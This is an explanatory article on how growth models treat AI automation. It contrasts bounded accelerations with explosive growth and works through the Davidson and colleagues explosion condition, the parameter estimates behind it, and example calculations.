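# Sharp but bounded growth accelerations from AI automation, and how they differ from a growth explosion

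## How growth models represent automation

Economic growth is the increase in the goods and services that an economy produces. Output per person in the United States has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years (Jones 2021, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*), a period that includes the arrival of the assembly line, the tractor and the computer. Artificial intelligence (AI) might change this by automating far more of the work that people now do, including research. In some mathematical models, automation past a certain point makes growth cause still faster growth, so that output approaches infinity at a finite date. In others, the growth rate rises, perhaps very sharply, and then levels off or falls. Both kinds of model use much the same few equations.

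The statistician I. J. Good argued in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines, because designing machines is one of those activities. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Decades later, the economists Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out when standard growth models would behave in that way, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examined for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy whether economics gave good reason to dismiss forecasts that AI would transform the economy this century. Davidson found that it did not, and judged growth in world output of more than 30% a year by 2100 to be plausible but far from certain.

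### Levels and growth rates

The level of output is how much an economy produces in a year. The growth rate is the percentage by which that level rises from one year to the next. Growth rates are easier to compare as doubling times. For small rates, the doubling time in years is roughly 70 divided by the percentage rate. Output doubles in about 35 years at 2% growth and in ten years at 7%. At 30%, where this rule is less accurate, output doubles in just over two and a half years.

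If a new technology makes every firm 10% more productive and takes ten years to spread, growth runs about one percentage point higher for those ten years, then returns to its old rate. The economy stays 10% richer than it would have been. Economists call this a level effect. Level effects can be large. A tenfold gain in output spread over ten years would also be one, though growth would be about 26% a year while it lasted. A few years of very fast growth are therefore not enough to tell whether an economy is in a bounded acceleration or a growth explosion.

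### Capital, labour and diminishing returns

A production function is a rule that gives output for any combination of inputs. The usual inputs are capital (machines, buildings, computers) and labour. A common form is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology, meaning how much the economy gets out of given inputs. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If only capital doubles, output rises by a factor of 2^(1/3), which is 26%. The extra machines have no extra people to run them, so each new machine adds less than the one before. That is what economists mean by diminishing returns to capital.

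Capital grows because people save part of output and invest it, and it shrinks because machines wear out. The yearly change in K is s × Y − δ × K, where s is the share of output saved and δ is the share of capital that wears out each year. If s = 20%, δ = 5%, and A, L and K all start at 1, then output is 1, investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05, so capital grows by 15% in the first year. But output grows more slowly than capital, and when K reaches 8, output is only 2. Investment and wear are then both 0.4, so growth stops. If people saved 25% instead, output would level off at about 2.24, which is another level effect.

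So saving alone cannot keep this economy growing. In the standard account, sustained growth comes from improving technology, A. When A grows at a steady rate, the economy approaches a balanced growth path, on which every quantity grows at its own constant rate. Output per person then grows faster than A, because part of each year's extra output becomes new capital. With the exponents above, if A grows 1.33% a year, output per person grows 2% a year.

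Labour holds back output in these models because capital accumulates along with output and labour does not, which makes labour the scarcer input (Trammell and Korinek, 2023, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*).

### Where technology comes from

Technology improves because people look for better ways of doing things. A new idea can raise everyone's productivity at the same time, because any number of people can use it at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use one spreadsheet program, which someone had to write only once.

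Early growth models built on this property had an awkward implication, namely that an economy with more researchers should grow faster, permanently. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, found that the history of industrialised countries did not bear this out, and proposed a version in which it takes ever more research to keep technology growing at the same pace. Its core is an ideas production function, a rule that turns research effort into technological progress:

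growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is the amount of research. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, so twice as many researchers may produce less than twice the progress. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

The ratio λ/β matters more than either number alone because it gives the returns to research, r, which is the percentage by which a 1% rise in research input improves a technology in the long run. If λ = 1 and β = 3, then r = 1/3, and research growth of 3% a year produces technological growth of 1% a year. If the number of researchers then doubles overnight and keeps growing by 3% a year, technological growth immediately rises from 1% to 2%. It then falls back towards 1%, because better technology makes further ideas harder to find. In the long run, technology is 26% above its old path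 (2^(1/3) again) and grows at the original 1% a year.

One third is about the value that the aggregate data suggest for the US economy, but individual technologies can look very different. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) report that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But density doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2010, for roughly twenty doublings, or a millionfold rise. Since 18 to the fifth power is about 1.9 million, r for chips is near 5.

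The evidence for AI software is less settled. Trammell and Korinek cite estimates that the computation needed for a given AI capability has roughly halved each year, which means efficiency has grown slightly faster than the number of AI researchers. These estimates put r above 1.

These figures are rough. The estimates for chips and software may be too high because they credit all the progress to research in those fields, when some of it may have come from advances in other industries. The economy-wide estimate may be too low. As research employed a growing share of the population, the average ability of researchers may have fallen, and Trammell and Korinek cite work that estimates r at about 3/5 after allowing for this. Average ability would not fall in this way if the added researchers were copies of one good AI system.

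In the long run, then, technology grows at r times the growth rate of research. As long as people do the research, this ties growth in technology to population growth, because researchers' share of the population cannot rise forever.

### Automation as tasks passing from labour to capital

The standard way to bring automation into such a model goes back to the economist Joseph Zeira, whose *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998) analysed innovations that reduce the need for labour and raise the need for capital. In the simplest version, output depends on a long list of tasks. A worker can do any of them. Once someone has invented the right machine for a task, a unit of capital can do it instead. If firms then assign workers and machines sensibly, and if tasks combine by multiplication, the whole list collapses into a familiar formula:

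Y = A × K^f × L^(1−f)

This is the earlier production function with f in place of one third. Here f is the automated share, the fraction of tasks, weighted by importance, that machines can do in place of people. Automating a task moves some of the exponent from labour to capital.

That small change weakens diminishing returns. On a balanced growth path, output per person grows at the growth rate of technology divided by 1 − f. If technology grows at 1.33% a year, output per person grows at 2% with a third of tasks automated, 4% with two thirds, and more than 13% with nine tenths. Each of these rates is bounded. The formula breaks down at f = 1, because labour drops out of the production function and output is A × K. Doubling the number of machines then doubles output, including the output of new machines, so capital can grow exponentially even if technology never improves again. If technology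 does improve, the growth rate itself keeps rising.

Economists who use this model admit that it fits the historical record poorly. Automation has gone on since the Industrial Revolution, so growth and capital's share of income should both have risen, but neither did in the United States for most of the twentieth century. One possible explanation is that people invented new tasks for labour as fast as machines took over old ones. Another, from Aghion and colleagues, is that tasks cannot easily substitute for one another, so the ones people still do limit overall growth. Under either explanation, the percentages in the last paragraph illustrate the mechanism but are poor forecasts.

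### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, more of something leads to still more of it. Capital and output form such a loop, because machines produce output and people invest part of that output in more machines. With a fixed workforce, this loop is too weak to sustain growth.

For most of history, a second feedback loop ran through population. In Davidson's account, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas, so world output grew faster and faster. On the estimates Davidson uses, its growth rate first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, families in the richest countries had fewer children as incomes rose, so more output no longer led to more people. Growth at the economic frontier has been roughly constant since about 1900, much as one would expect if this account is right.

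Automation could close the loop again, because output can buy more machines much more readily than it can buy more people. If machines do the work of researchers, higher output pays for more research, which raises output further. The strength of this feedback depends heavily on the returns to research. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if machines did all research while making goods still required people, and r were one third, long-run technology growth would rise from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. Technology would probably advance much faster for a while as capital moved into research, but the feedback would be too weak to make growth accelerate without limit.

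### When a loop runs away

One equation captures the difference between a weak loop and a strong one:

dy/dt = y^p

The left-hand side is the speed at which some quantity y increases. The exponent p measures how strongly that speed depends on how much y there is already. Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, y^(p−1), which falls as y increases if p − 1 is negative, stays constant if it is zero, and rises if it is positive.

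If p is below 1, the growth rate falls as y rises, though y still increases without limit. With p = 1/2, for example, the growth rate falls to a tenth of its initial value by the time y has grown a hundredfold. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate stays constant, so y grows exponentially. If p is above 1, the growth rate rises with y, and y becomes infinite at a finite date.

That last claim surprises most people, since it seems that a quantity should need for ever to become infinite. The case p = 2 shows why it does not. Write y₀ for the starting value. Dividing dy/dt = y² by y² and integrating gives

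1/y = 1/y₀ − t

The right-hand side reaches zero when t = 1/y₀, and at that moment y is infinite. Starting from y₀ = 1, the first doubling takes half a unit of time, the second a quarter, and the third an eighth. Continuing this way, infinitely many doublings take one unit of time in total.

To put this in years, choose the units so that output starts at 1 and grows at first by 2% a year.

| Years from start | Output | Growth rate at that moment |
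|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% |
| 25 | 2 | 4% |
| 37.5 | 4 | 8% |
| 43.75 | 8 | 16% |
| 46.9 | 16 | 32% |
| 50 | infinite | infinite |

This economy looks fairly ordinary for the first half of its life, and nearly all the acceleration comes in the last few years. The date it reaches infinity is also very sensitive to p. In the general solution in Aghion and colleagues, the time to infinity is 1 / [(p − 1) × the initial growth rate], so with the same 2% start, p = 1.1 gives 500 years instead of 50.

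The date at which a growth curve reaches infinity is not a literal forecast. Davidson describes a similar curve, fitted to world output since 10,000 BCE, that reaches infinity by 2047 when extrapolated, even though growth at the frontier has not sped up for more than a century.

The value of p differs across the loops in this section. Capital accumulation with a fixed workforce has p = 1/3, ignoring depreciation, so its growth rate falls over time. Fully automated production with unchanging technology has p = 1. For a technology that supplies its own research effort, as when better software does proportionally more software research, the ideas production function gives p = 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when r is above 1. With λ = 1, the value of β for the whole US economy gives p = −1, and the value for chips gives p = 1.8. Trammell and Korinek observe that growth could easily explode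 if chips were the only input to automated chip research, but that is a strong assumption.

Actual economies have several of these feedback loops at once, and loops that are each too weak to cause explosive growth may cause it together. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive, while higher output funds more research in all of them. In their model, growth explodes if the combined strength of these loops outweighs the rate at which ideas get harder to find.

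## What separates an explosion from a bounded acceleration

Writers on AI and growth use "explosive" in several senses. Some mean growth above a certain speed, while others mean a growth path of a certain shape, whatever its speed. An economy's growth can therefore be explosive in one sense but not the other.

### Definitions by rate

Davidson calls growth explosive when world output grows by more than 30% a year, about ten times today's rate of about 3%. The growth rate has risen tenfold before, but Davidson calls growth of 30% a year "wholly unprecedented". Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, also start from growth ten times faster than today's, and specify that world output in some year must exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. This excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut output by 40% and it then rebounded by 50%, it would still be 10%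 below its old peak.

A single year of fast growth can pass either test. In *The Great Inflection?* (2023), Clancy and Besiroglu debated a more demanding version, which requires growth of at least ten times the past century's average for at least a decade. Output per person grew by roughly 2% a year over that century, so it would have to grow by at least about 20% a year. Ten years of growth at 20% would multiply output per person by about six, which takes some 90 years at 2%.

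### Definitions by shape

Aghion and colleagues classify growth paths by their eventual behavior and set no minimum speed. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but is finite at every date. In a "Type II" growth explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date, as it does under dy/dt = y^p when p is above 1. Growth is super-exponential in both types because the growth rate rises without limit. From here on, "explosion" without a label means Type II.

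Type I arises, for example, when machines do all production and technology keeps improving. Output is then A × K, and it grows at the rate

g + s × A − δ

where g is the growth rate of technology and, as before, s is the saving share and δ the share of capital that wears out. Suppose that s = 20%, δ = 5% and g = 2%, and that a unit of capital at first produces a quarter of a unit of output a year. Growth starts at 2%. It reaches 7% after 35 years, 17% after 70 and 37% after 105. It never stops rising, but output is finite however long one waits.

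Many growth models have no room for such a path, because they make the speed of improvement a power of the current level, and any power above 1 leads to a singularity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that other equations do produce something between exponential growth and a singularity. His main example is

dA/dt = A × log A

Suppose A increases at speed f(A) = A × log A. Its growth rate is then log A, which rises without limit as A rises. A becomes infinite at a finite date only if the total time it needs to pass through every level is finite. That time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. The integral is finite for f(A) = A². For f(A) = A × log A, the time needed to reach level A grows like log(log A), which is very slow but has no upper limit, so A stays finite at every date.

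If growth starts at 2% a year and the growth rate itself rises by 5% a year, the growth rate doubles about every 14 years and reaches 32% after about 57. It stays finite at every date because each doubling takes as long as the one before. Growth also starts at 2% on the path described earlier that becomes infinite after 50 years, but there each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the previous one. The first takes 25 years and the second 12.5, so infinitely many doublings fit into 50 years.

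Ord thinks super-exponential growth normally takes this in-between form, because growth cannot reach a singularity if every pass through a feedback loop takes some minimum time. Davidson and colleagues define explosive growth as super-exponential growth, without requiring a singularity. In power-law models, growth is super-exponential exactly when it leads to a singularity, so the choice of definition makes no difference.

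### Three kinds of bounded acceleration

An acceleration without any of these properties can still be very large. It can take three forms, with quite different outcomes for the economy.

A level effect multiplies output by a factor M over T years and then stops. With underlying growth of 2% a year, output grows by a factor of 1.02 × M^(1/T) each year during those T years, and by 1.02 each year afterwards. If the effect doubles output over five years, growth is 17% a year for those five years and 2% a year afterwards.

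In a temporary surge, the economy starts far below a new growth path and moves towards it. Growth is fastest at the start, when the gap is widest, and slows as the gap closes. Suppose both the old and new paths grow 2% a year, the new path is M times as high as the old one, and the economy closes a fraction c of the remaining gap each year, measured in logarithms. After t years, output is 1.02^t × M^(1 − (1 − c)^t) times its starting level. As with a level effect, output ends up higher, but the pace depends on how quickly the economy adjusts. A sudden doubling of the number of researchers causes this kind of surge in technology. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that rapid automation could produce a surge large enough to count as explosive even if it did not last.

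The remaining possibility is a permanently higher constant growth rate. Trammell and Korinek give an example in which machines can do all work but production still needs land, which is in fixed supply and earns 5% of income. Growth then equals the growth rate of technology divided by land's share of income, 0.05. If technology improves by 1.33% a year, growth rises permanently from 2% to a continuously compounded rate of 26.7%, or about 31% a year.

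The table shows all three over ten years. For the surge, the new path is four times as high as the old one, and the economy closes a quarter of the gap each year. Each cell gives growth during the year, then output at the end of the year. Output starts at 1.

| Year | Level effect | Temporary surge | Permanently higher growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17%, 1.17 | 44%, 1.44 | 31%, 1.31 |
| 2 | 17%, 1.37 | 32%, 1.91 | 31%, 1.70 |
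| 3 | 17%, 1.61 | 24%, 2.37 | 31%, 2.23 |
| 5 | 17%, 2.21 | 14%, 3.18 | 31%, 3.79 |
| 6 | 2%, 2.25 | 11%, 3.52 | 31%, 4.95 |
| 10 | 2%, 2.44 | 5%, 4.51 | 31%, 14.4 |

For the first three years, the economy with the temporary surge is the richest of the three. But after twenty years, its output is about six times the starting level, compared with more than two hundred times for the economy with permanently higher growth.

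### Hard cases

The next table applies four definitions to five economies. If an economy takes a long time to meet a rate definition, the table gives the approximate time.

| Economy | More than 30% in one year | At least 20% for a decade | Growth rate rises without limit | Infinite at a finite date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 10% a year while catching up | No | No | No | No |
| Grows 40% a year for five years, then 2% | Yes | No | No | No |
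| Doubles every year for ever | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fully automated production, starting at 2% growth | After 90 years | After 70 years | Yes | No |
| dy/dt = y^1.1, starting at 2% growth | After 460 years | After 445 years | Yes | Yes |

The top row represents the growth miracles of East Asia. Besiroglu cites South Korea, Singapore, Hong Kong and China, which all grew at double-digit rates at times, as precedents for very fast growth. At 10% a year, output doubles roughly every seven years. This was catch-up growth, in which these economies could adopt methods and machines that richer countries already had. Such a surge is temporary, because a country that has caught up has nothing left to copy. Clancy grants the precedent but points out that nobody attributes this growth to a sudden influx of intelligence. The precedent shows that people can build factories, roads and cities several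 times faster than rich countries now do. It is much weaker evidence about the world as a whole, which has no richer economy to copy from.

Definitions by shape look worst when output doubles every year. Output would be a thousand times higher after ten years and a billion times higher after thirty, yet this would count as a bounded acceleration because the growth rate never changes. Researchers also take the possibility of steady growth at extreme rates seriously. Erdil and Besiroglu model an economy that invests in AI workers while technology does not improve. Growth settles above 30% a year if the hardware and electricity for one AI worker cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They very roughly estimate this cost at $15,000, and at that cost saving 20% of output would be enough.

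Definitions based on growth rates work badly for the bottom row. Output in that economy is heading toward infinity from the first day, but its growth stays below the 30% standard for more than four centuries. Five years at 40% are also a problem, because whether they count as an explosion depends entirely on whether the definition includes a minimum duration. It would be odd to dismiss them, since output would rise more than fivefold.

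### Is today's growth part of an explosion already?

Growth of 2% a year is extremely fast by the standards of prehistory, so the modern economy may be on a super-exponential path, in a stretch that looks slow. Two well-known interpretations of the long-run record classify the present differently.

Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted two million years of estimated world output with a few periods of steady growth, which he called hunting, farming and industry. *The Great Cycle Rule*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, puts the doubling time at about 250,000 years for foragers, 1,000 years for farmers and 15 years for industry. On this reading, history is a series of lasting jumps between constant growth rates, of which today's is the latest. Hanson took the pattern as weak evidence that another mode might appear within a century, with a doubling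 time of days. Such growth would far exceed the 30% standard, but the acceleration would still be bounded because growth would settle at a new constant rate.

Roodman instead fits one continuously accelerating process, with random shocks, to world output since 10,000 BCE. This produces the curve that reaches infinity around 2047. In Roodman's (2026) model, an explosion is all but inevitable, and 2047 is only the median date. The model fits the data closely, with most historical observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. But Roodman does not expect infinite output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he read the result as a sign that the human trajectory is unstable, and thought that a future economic explosion could be big without reaching infinity.

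The data don't settle which of these readings is right. Estimates of output in the distant past are mostly guesswork, and very different curves fit them closely. Commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, someone who had written a paper of this kind conceded that the data are so bad that advanced statistics may offer no more insight than verbal debate. Population figures are also mixed. In *Imminent Peak of World Population and CO2 Emissions*, Yakovenko finds that population at first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,400 years, then gradually became super-exponential and accelerated again around 1700.

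Recent data are far better, and they show no acceleration. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) compared two models of productivity across many countries and periods. In one, productivity rises by a constant percentage, and in the other by a constant amount, so the percentage slowly falls. Statistical tests favoured the constant amount even when the researchers started from a strong presumption against it. If they are right, modern productivity growth is slower than exponential. The long-run record is a good reason not to treat 2% growth as fixed, but it gives little guidance on whether any future acceleration would be bounded.

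### Two paths that look alike

In the earlier example, growth starts at 2% and output becomes infinite after 50 years. Growth reaches 16% after 43.75 years, when output is eight times its starting level. A second economy could be identical up to that point, but with growth that then stays at 16%. No data from the first 43 years could distinguish the two. About three years after they diverge, output is 16 times its starting level in the first economy and about 13 times in the second, a gap that statisticians might attribute to a boom. By year 50, output is infinite in the first economy and about 22 times its starting level in the second.

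If growth levelled off at 32% instead, both economies would pass the 30% standard, and only one would explode.

Growth can follow a curve with a singularity for decades without heading for one. In 1960, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot) fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population estimates and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke: it was von Foerster's birthday, and the paper gave a margin of error of five and a half years either way. But the curve was serious work, and according to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, it matched actual population until the 1990s, about thirty years after publication. It also implied that population would be doubling every six months by the end of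 2025.

Noise makes the problem harder. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) models AI improvements as arriving at random moments and calculates how many an observer must see to tell acceleration from steady progress. For improvements of 10% each, a 5% error rate and the feedback strength the paper uses as an illustration, its formula gives roughly 29 improvements, by which time the AI's capability has risen about sixteenfold. The observer in the model also knows the initial pace and exactly how much acceleration to look for, which nobody knows in practice.

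### Which differences matter

The best argument for defining explosive growth by its rate is that the rate is what would affect people. Wages, savings, elections and laws would all have to adjust to changes within a few years, and it would hardly matter to anyone what the growth curve does in the limit. In Trammell and Korinek's model economy with land, the fixed supply of land prevents super-exponential growth, but they call this "a technicality" when land earns only 5% of income, since growth still rises more than tenfold. Ord, who works on the mathematics of singularities, is unsure whether anyone in the field believes that a real quantity will become infinite. He also notes that if AI made AI research run ten times as fast, each year would bring a decade of progress and many of the same dangers, without changing the shape of the curve.

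Using a growth rate also makes forecasts testable. Besiroglu gave a 65% chance that AI able to do most or all human work would lead to ten years of tenfold growth, while Clancy gave 10% to 20%. Official statistics could one day settle that disagreement, but they could never show that a growth rate will rise forever. As Ord stresses, whether a path ends in a singularity depends on how the feedback behaves at every level up to infinity, which no finite set of measurements can establish without strong assumptions about the equation.

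One reason to define an explosion by the shape of its growth is that a growth rate alone is a poor guide to the next year. In the first table, the surging economy grows by 32% in its second year and the economy with permanently higher growth by 31%, although the latter has better prospects. Telling them apart requires knowing why each is growing, and whether growth is using up its own cause or adding to it. The 30% threshold is also arbitrary. If land earned 6% of income instead of 5%, Trammell and Korinek's economy would grow by about 25% a year and fall below the threshold, though nothing important about it would have changed.

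Growth in AI capability is also harder to measure than growth in output, for which economists have reasonably settled methods. Ord points out that progress in chess programs looks linear on the usual rating scale and exponential when measured by the odds of winning. Whether capability is growing super-exponentially can likewise depend on the choice of scale. A singularity is less sensitive to that choice, because if a quantity becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm.

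Both arguments seem right but incomplete. A forecaster needs to know how fast growth becomes, how long it stays fast, and how much output has multiplied by the time it slows. The 30% standard captures only part of the first, and the cause of the growth is the best available guide to the other two. The distinction between a true singularity and growth that is merely super-exponential makes almost no practical difference, since some limit will stop either one long before output becomes infinite.

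In Ord's own picture of an intelligence explosion, for example, AI capability first grows at the pace of human research. Growth speeds up as AI takes over the work, settles at a much faster steady rate, and finally flattens out near some ceiling. This path has no singularity, and anyone planning for it would mainly want to know how fast growth gets and how high the ceiling is.

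## The explosion condition and growth just below it

Ord considers a single feedback loop, in which AI improves AI. Davidson and colleagues study an economy with several loops running at once. In a May 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) paper, they derive an inequality that separates economies that explode from those that do not. It depends only on quantities that economists can at least try to estimate: labour's share of income, the returns to research in three kinds of technology, and the share of tasks that AI can do in each sector.

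### The model

The model economy has one sector that produces output and three that do research. Software research makes AI programs more efficient, so that the same chips do more work. Hardware research improves the chips, so that the same money buys more computing power. General research covers everything else that raises productivity.

Output follows a production function like the one in the first section:

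Y = A × K^α × E^(1−α)

K is ordinary capital, and α is capital's share of income, about 0.4, which leaves 0.6 for labour. E is effective labour, which combines people with AI:

E = L^(1−f) × Z^f

L is human labour, Z is AI labour, and f is the automated share, measured here as a fraction of the tasks that labour used to do. Each sector has its own version of this equation with its own automated share: f_Y for output, f_S for software research, f_H for hardware research and f_A for general research. The three research sectors turn effective labour into better technology through the ideas production function described earlier.

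AI labour is software quality multiplied by computing power:

Z = S × C

An AI company can double Z by doubling its computing power or by halving the computing power its programs need. Society spends a fixed share of output on computing, and each unit of spending buys more as hardware quality, H, improves.

More AI labour therefore leads to still more AI labour in several ways. It raises output, part of which pays for more chips. It speeds up hardware research, which makes chips better, and software research, which lets each chip do more. It also speeds up general research, which raises output and so pays for more chips.

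### Adding up the growth rates

The condition comes from asking when a balanced growth path can exist. Here g_Y is the growth rate of output, g_Z is that of AI labour, and so on, while n_Y, n_S, n_H and n_A are the growth rates of human labour in the four sectors.

In the long run, computing power grows as fast as spending on it, plus the rate at which hardware quality improves. Adding the growth of software quality gives the growth of AI labour:

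g_Z = g_S + g_H + g_Y

Each term on the right depends in turn on g_Z. Technology still grows at r times the growth rate of research input, but that input is now partly human and partly AI. For software,

g_S = r_S × [(1 − f_S) × n_S + f_S × g_Z]

and the equations for hardware and general technology have the same form.

Output grows by g_A because technology improves, by α × g_K because capital accumulates, and by 1 − α times the growth of effective labour. On a balanced path capital grows as fast as output, so g_K equals g_Y. Collecting the g_Y terms and dividing by 1 − α gives

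g_Y = g_A/(1 − α) + (1 − f_Y) × n_Y + f_Y × g_Z

The division by 1 − α allows for the extra capital that better technology pays for.

Putting all this into the equation for g_Z leaves two kinds of term. Some are multiples of g_Z, and the rest come from growth in human labour. So

g_Z = V × g_Z + c

where

V = f_Y + f_S × r_S + f_H × r_H + f_A × r_A/(1 − α)

c = (1 − f_Y) × n_Y + (1 − f_S) × r_S × n_S + (1 − f_H) × r_H × n_H + (1 − f_A) × r_A × n_A/(1 − α)

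and the solution is

g_Z = c/(1 − V)

V is the condition value, and c is the contribution of human labour growth. The explosion condition is V > 1.

To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI labour rises by 1% for some reason outside the loops. The loops then add a further V%, then V²%, and so on. If V is one half, the total rise is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + …, or 2%. If V is 1 or more, the sum grows without limit, and no balanced path exists.

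That alone does not prove that output reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, V is exactly 1 when production is fully automated and nothing else is, and the previous section showed that growth then rises for ever without a singularity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025) supply the missing step in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, a set of slides on an earlier version of the model. They write the speed of each accumulating quantity as a product of powers of all the others, a many-variable version of dy/dt = y^p, and collect the exponents in a matrix. The system explodes if the matrix has an eigenvalue above 1, just as a single loop explodes if p is above 1. This test gives the same inequality as before.

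They also apply the test to an economy without AI, in which capital supplies about a tenth of the input to research. With their figures, the loop from capital to research to output and back to capital has a strength of only about 0.05, so it is unsurprising that laboratory equipment has never caused a growth explosion.

### How much automation it takes

Davidson and colleagues set r_S at about 1, r_H at 5, r_A at 0.32 and labour's share at 0.6. The condition becomes

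f_Y + f_S + 5 × f_H + 0.53 × f_A > 1

The first four thresholds below are theirs. The last three follow from the same inequality.

| Where AI automates tasks | Share needed for an explosion |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| Hardware research alone | 20% |
| Software research alone | About 100% |
| Every sector except hardware research | 39% |
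| Output alone | More than 100%, so never |
| General research alone | Never, since V cannot exceed 0.53 |

Hardware research supplies two thirds of the condition value when automation is equal everywhere, because its returns are so high. A task automated in hardware research counts five times as much as one automated in the production of output. In a later column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues put this ratio at about ten, but that figure fits the comparison with general research (5 against 0.53) much better.

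Thirteen per cent sounds very low, as Davidson and colleagues concede. It is low because tasks combine by multiplication, so adding enough AI labour to a few tasks can make up for a shortage of people on the rest. With 13% of tasks automated, a thousandfold increase in AI labour multiplies effective labour by about 2.5, even if the human workforce doesn't grow. That gain is small for so much AI, but it keeps growing without limit as AI labour increases, and the returns of 5 in hardware research magnify it. In the same paper, Davidson and colleagues also study a version with weak links, which removes this property, and one with a factor in fixed supply.

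### How firm the estimates are

The 2025 slides list the quality of the parameter estimates among the things the model does not address. Their figures for software were 0.825 for computer chess and about 1.3 for other software, so an r_S of 1 is a round number between them.

The newest estimate of r, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), is 1.07. It is the growth rate of the efficiency with which AI systems do a fixed set of tasks (about 92% a year, continuously compounded) divided by the growth rate of the research staff of leading AI companies (about 86%). The efficiency growth rate is the less certain of the two. Tadepalli pools four estimates of it, and the published figures differ by a factor of ten. In simulations that draw every input from its plausible range, r exceeds 1 in 56% of cases.

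The table lists this alongside earlier estimates that Tadepalli collected. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, which substitute each central estimate into the explosion condition and hold the other parameters fixed.

| Field | Central estimate of r_S | Range | Threshold, software research alone | Threshold, all sectors equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Never | 13.6% |
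| AI efficiency on fixed tasks | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 93% | 13.2% |
| Computer vision, first estimate | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 83% | 12.9% |
| Computer vision, second estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 79% | 12.8% |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 53% | 11.9% |

So the uncertainty about software is crucial to whether automating AI software research alone could cause an explosion, but it hardly matters if automation spreads evenly. The 13% threshold depends far more on hardware. It would be 20% if r_H were 2.5, and 28% if r_H were 1, the same as for software.

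A value of 5 may be too high for this purpose. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that Bloom and colleagues measured research input in dollars, which pay for equipment as well as people. Returns to labour alone must be lower, and AI labour replaces only the people. However, the 2025 slides report no sign that returns have fallen over the history of chip-making.

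Davidson and Korinek co-wrote that paper with others, and its supplement gives the fullest account of possible errors in the software figures. Existing estimates come from years in which computing power grew very fast, and some software advances pay off only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains only with a lot of computing power. If growth in computing power caused some of the gains attributed to software research, the true r is lower. Most estimates also leave out gains made after a model's initial training, which would make the true r higher. Researchers often measure research effort by counting people who have published papers, and that could bias the result either way, depending on how broadly they define the field.

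A more basic difficulty is that most estimates measure how efficiently developers can train a model, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how cheaply they can run it. Tadepalli partly addresses this by focusing mainly on running costs. Another difficulty is that economists have tested the ideas production function only on growth of a few per cent a year. Chan and colleagues doubt that it holds for enormous amounts of research labour, because some problems must be solved in a particular order.

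### Why 8% already doubles growth

Below the threshold, the economy has a balanced path on which AI labour grows at c/(1 − V), where V is the condition value. The factor 1/(1 − V) is 2 when V is 0.5, 4 at 0.75, 10 at 0.9 and 100 at 0.99, so growth rises steeply well before the threshold. Davidson and colleagues calculate that automating 8% of tasks everywhere is enough to double the long-run growth rate of output.

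The reason is easiest to see if human labour grows at the same rate in every sector. The equations above then collapse, and automation multiplies output growth by

(1 − f)/(1 − 7.53 × f)

As f rises, the numerator falls a little because people do fewer of the tasks, while the denominator falls seven and a half times as fast. The ratio passes 2 when f is just over 7%, close to the 8% in the paper, and reaches 2.3 at 8%. It then rises to infinity over the next five percentage points of automation.

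### The same condition value, very different growth

Human labour has been growing faster in some sectors than in others. In the paper, human research input grows by 110% a year in software, 7.4% in hardware and 4% in general research, while labour in the output sector grows by 1%. Multiplied by the returns to research, these rates roughly reproduce recent experience, in which software efficiency triples each year, chips double their computing power per dollar in a little under two years, and general technology improves by 1.3% a year.

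What follows is a new calculation from the formulas above, not a result in the paper, and all its growth rates are continuously compounded. Suppose AI automates 10% of tasks in every sector. The condition value is 0.75, so the economy does not explode. With the paper's rates for human labour,

c = 0.9 × (1% + 110% + 5 × 7.4% + 0.53 × 4%) = 135%

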